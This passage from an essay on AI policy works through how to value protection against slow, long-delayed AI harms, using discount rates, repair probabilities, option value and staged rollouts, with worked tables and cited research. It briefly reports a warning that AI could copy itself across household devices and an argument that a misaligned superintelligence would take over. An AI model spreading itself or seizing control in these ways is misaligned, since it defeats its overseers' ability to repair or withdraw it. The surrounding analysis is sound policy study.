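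Compensation depends on finding both the victim and the company responsible. PFAS manufacturers agreed to settlements of more than $11 billion in 2023, according to the LPE Project's *How environmental law created a world awash in toxins*. Two of the largest manufacturers had known of possible health problems for some fifty years. Most of the money went to water suppliers for testing and filtering. Chemists could show the suppliers what was in the water, but no similar test can show which AI system ranked a job applicant too low in 2030. Bogen thinks individual victims of gradual AI harm will almost certainly be impossible to identify. Even the EU's 25-year expiry period would have ended before a harm in year 40.

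A government can make someone pay even when the science is uncertain. Zaleski reports in *Material Concerns* that a US appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the EPA could classify two PFAS as hazardous substances despite "acknowledged uncertainties". The classification can make polluters liable for clean-up. But the EPA had a particular chemical at a particular site, which gives officials much more evidence than a slight bias in a retired chatbot's advice would.

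A developer can switch off a hosted AI model in an afternoon, whereas stripping asbestos from a school takes weeks. But reversing what the model has already done may be much harder than switching it off. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explains that undoing a faulty update can require the earlier settings, compatible versions of other software and a saved copy of the agent's memory. If the agent has changed outside systems, people may have to correct those changes one at a time, and some are irreversible.

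Repairs can also cause harm. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or pay bills. One man spent a weekend in jail because he could not pay his bail. Future systems might also be hard to remove because they spread. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that AI could soon copy itself between internet-connected household devices. However, Wright (2026) notes in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’* that the experiments used weak security and did not produce a fully autonomous version.

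### A defect that may cost $10 billion

Suppose a developer discovers a defect shortly before releasing a system. It has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm in 40 years, and preventing it costs $100 million today. The expected harm is $500 million, and its present value depends on the method:

| Method | Value of preventing the harm | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | $500 million | Yes |
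| 2% a year | $226 million | Yes |
| 3% a year | $153 million | Yes |
| 7% a year | $33 million | No |
| Cut-off after 25 years | Zero | No |

The developer should pay at any discount rate below about 4.1%, the rate at which $500 million in 40 years is worth $100 million today. This break-even rate is only as reliable as the estimated 5% chance of harm. It falls to 2.3% if the chance is 2.5% and rises to 5.9% if the chance is 10%.

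The calculation so far assumes that the defect stays in place for 40 years. If each system has a 5% chance every year of being retired or repaired, only 13% still have the defect in year 40. The expected harm before discounting falls to $64 million, so the safeguard is no longer worth its price even at a discount rate of zero.

At a discount rate of 2%, the $64 million is worth $29 million today. An analyst who ignored repair and discounted at 7% would get $33 million, so it may seem harmless to cover the chance of repair with a higher discount rate. But the two methods give similar answers only if repair really has the same chance every year and always comes in time. These variants show what happens otherwise:

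| What happens to the defect | Expected harm, undiscounted | At 2% |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in place | $500 million | $226 million |
| 5% chance of repair or retirement each year | $64 million | $29 million |
| Equally likely to have a 10% yearly chance or none | $254 million | $115 million |
| 5% yearly chance, but the harm comes from exposure in the first five years | $387 million | $175 million |

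In the third row, the developer does not know whether the system will stay on the developer's servers, where it can be repaired, or spread through downloads, where it cannot. The average yearly chance of repair is still 5%, but the expected harm is four times as large as in the second row because nearly all of it comes from the download case. In the last row, people fall ill in year 40 because they used the system before year 5, so later repairs do not help them. In both rows, the safeguard is worth buying at a discount rate of 2% but not at a flat rate of 7%.

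Bogen's history of chemical regulation offers another reason to keep the chance of repair separate from the discount rate. In the 1970s, US agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions. In 1983 a National Academy of Sciences report, known as the Red Book, recommended separating the question of how large a risk is from what to do about it. The chance that engineers will repair a system belongs to the first question, and how much people in 2066 matter belongs to the second. If a developer reports only that it used a 7% rate, readers can't tell whether it expects a repair or cares less about later victims.

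Outsiders can also check an openly stated repair rate. At 5% a year, engineers should have repaired or retired about 40% of such systems after ten years. If the true figure is only 10%, the developer can correct the estimate with 30 years left to act.

### Will later AI repair the damage?

A developer might reply that 5% a year is too pessimistic, because AI in 2050 will be able to fix the defect in minutes or cure any illness it has caused. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a general form of this reply, which holds that people should concentrate on getting a superintelligent AI's goals right and leave other problems until later. If its goals are badly wrong, the argument goes, the AI will take over and most other problems will no longer matter, and if its goals are good, it can solve those problems for us.

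The reply can change the decision even if later AI is not certain to prevent the harm. In the $10 billion case with no other repairs, and without discounting, the safeguard stops being worthwhile if later AI has more than an 80% chance of preventing the harm for free. At a discount rate of 2%, that threshold falls to 56%. Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years could reasonably put the chance that high for an ordinary software fault.

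However, defects that survive for decades are unlikely to be typical. In the third row of the table, half of the defects have a 10% yearly chance of repair and the other half have none. After ten years, about three-quarters of the remaining defects cannot be repaired, and the average repair rate has fallen from 5% to 2.6%. Early success at repairing defects is therefore weak evidence that the remaining ones can be repaired. A later AI may also have learned from the faulty model's output and so miss the same defects.

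To complete a repair, someone has to write a correction, find the affected machines, persuade their owners to install it and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Greater intelligence would help the AI with much of this, but would not give it access to a computer that its owner keeps offline.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject leaving everything to later AI. Some problems arise before such AI exists, and some harms can only be prevented early. If hospitals stop training doctors to work unaided in 2030, an excellent AI teacher in 2050 cannot undo the missed diagnoses in between or any deaths that resulted. Early action may also be politically easier, since developers might agree to a shared compensation fund more readily before anyone knows whose systems will cause harm.

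Assessors should therefore count later repair, but estimate its likelihood and cost separately for each kind of harm. An 80% chance of repair may be reasonable for a fault in a hosted program, but it would be much harder to justify for a disease that starts years before anyone notices it.

### Keeping the option to stop

People who cannot agree on such estimates can still look for choices that leave them free to change course. This freedom has a value of its own if new information will arrive in time for them to act on it. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the idea to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that an irreversible decision loses value because it prevents people from responding to what they learn later. They called this lost value "quasi-option value".

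Gans's model of AI adoption makes it possible to calculate this value. Suppose a system brings benefits of 100 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of also causing damage of 300 in each. In the model, damage comes to light only through use, and the more people use the system, the more likely someone is to notice. Without discounting, the expected results are:

| Rollout | Expected net benefit |
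|---|---|
| Everyone at once, reversible | 80 |
| 58% of users first, irreversible | 30 |
| Everyone at once, irreversible | 20 |
| Nobody until the second period | 10 |

With a reversible rollout, the expected net benefit is 10 in the first period. In the second, there is a 70% chance that the system is safe and brings another 100, and otherwise people stop using it. The second period is therefore worth 70 on average, compared with 10 if people cannot stop, so the ability to stop is worth 60. When adoption is irreversible, starting with about 58% of users best balances learning about the damage against being unable to reverse it.

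Gans concludes that faster adoption can be safer in the long run if harms appear only in real use and people can reverse the adoption. The result changes if testing can reveal the harm without a public release. In the same example, waiting for a perfect laboratory test would be worth 70, far more than any irreversible rollout.

Slow harm is a problem for both approaches. If the damage stays hidden until after the second period, the reversible rollout is worth 20, the same as the irreversible one, because nobody has a reason to stop. Reversibility is therefore most useful for late harm when an early indicator exists, such as the adenoma detection rate for missed cancers.

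Waiting also has a downside. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that people learn about a technology's danger as time passes, regardless of how many use it. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Each industry using the technology would then have a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The estimated chance of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

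The best rollout in this example takes about 40 years to reach every industry if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth. If it adds 1.8 points, the rollout takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology would do more damage in a disaster. By year 40, an industry still waiting for the 1.8-point technology would produce about half as much as it could with it. Acemoglu and Lensman say the inputs are very uncertain, so these dates are best read as illustrations.

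*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many of the assumptions it considers, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. The pause keeps some of the option value, but a brief pause would reveal little about a harm that takes 20 years to appear.

A regulator could also let use grow gradually. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a cap on how far a technology can expand in each period, which regulators adjust as they learn. The paper proves that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator does not know what the company has learned privately. Slower growth also leaves more time for safety research and new laws. But the method only reduces the need for a forecast, because the regulator still needs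 its own estimate of the danger to choose the cap.

For a single company, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes a pilot as a middle option between full deployment and waiting. A pilot costs something and delays most of the benefits, but the company learns how the system works in its own business, which it would not learn by waiting.

A promise to withdraw an AI system is worth little if nobody has tested whether it can be withdrawn. *Real Option AI* (2025) suggests measuring how long withdrawal takes and whether other systems depend on the one being removed. People also need the authority to withdraw it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) notes that an advisory panel is not enough if its findings never reach those who control contracts and deployment. For a hospital, a realistic test might be to switch the AI off for a week each year and see whether the doctors can still do the work.

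The developer with the $10 billion defect might have a cheaper option than the $100 million safeguard: keeping the model on its own servers for ten years before publishing the weights, at a cost to itself of $15 million. If the defect would otherwise stay in place, and there is a 50% chance that someone finds and fixes it during those ten years, the delay prevents $250 million of expected harm. Preventing that harm is worth $113 million at a discount rate of 2% and $17 million at 7%, so people who disagree about the rate could still agree to wait. But if outside users would have gained $30 million a year from the weights, the delay costs them $300 million, more than even the undiscounted harm it prevents.
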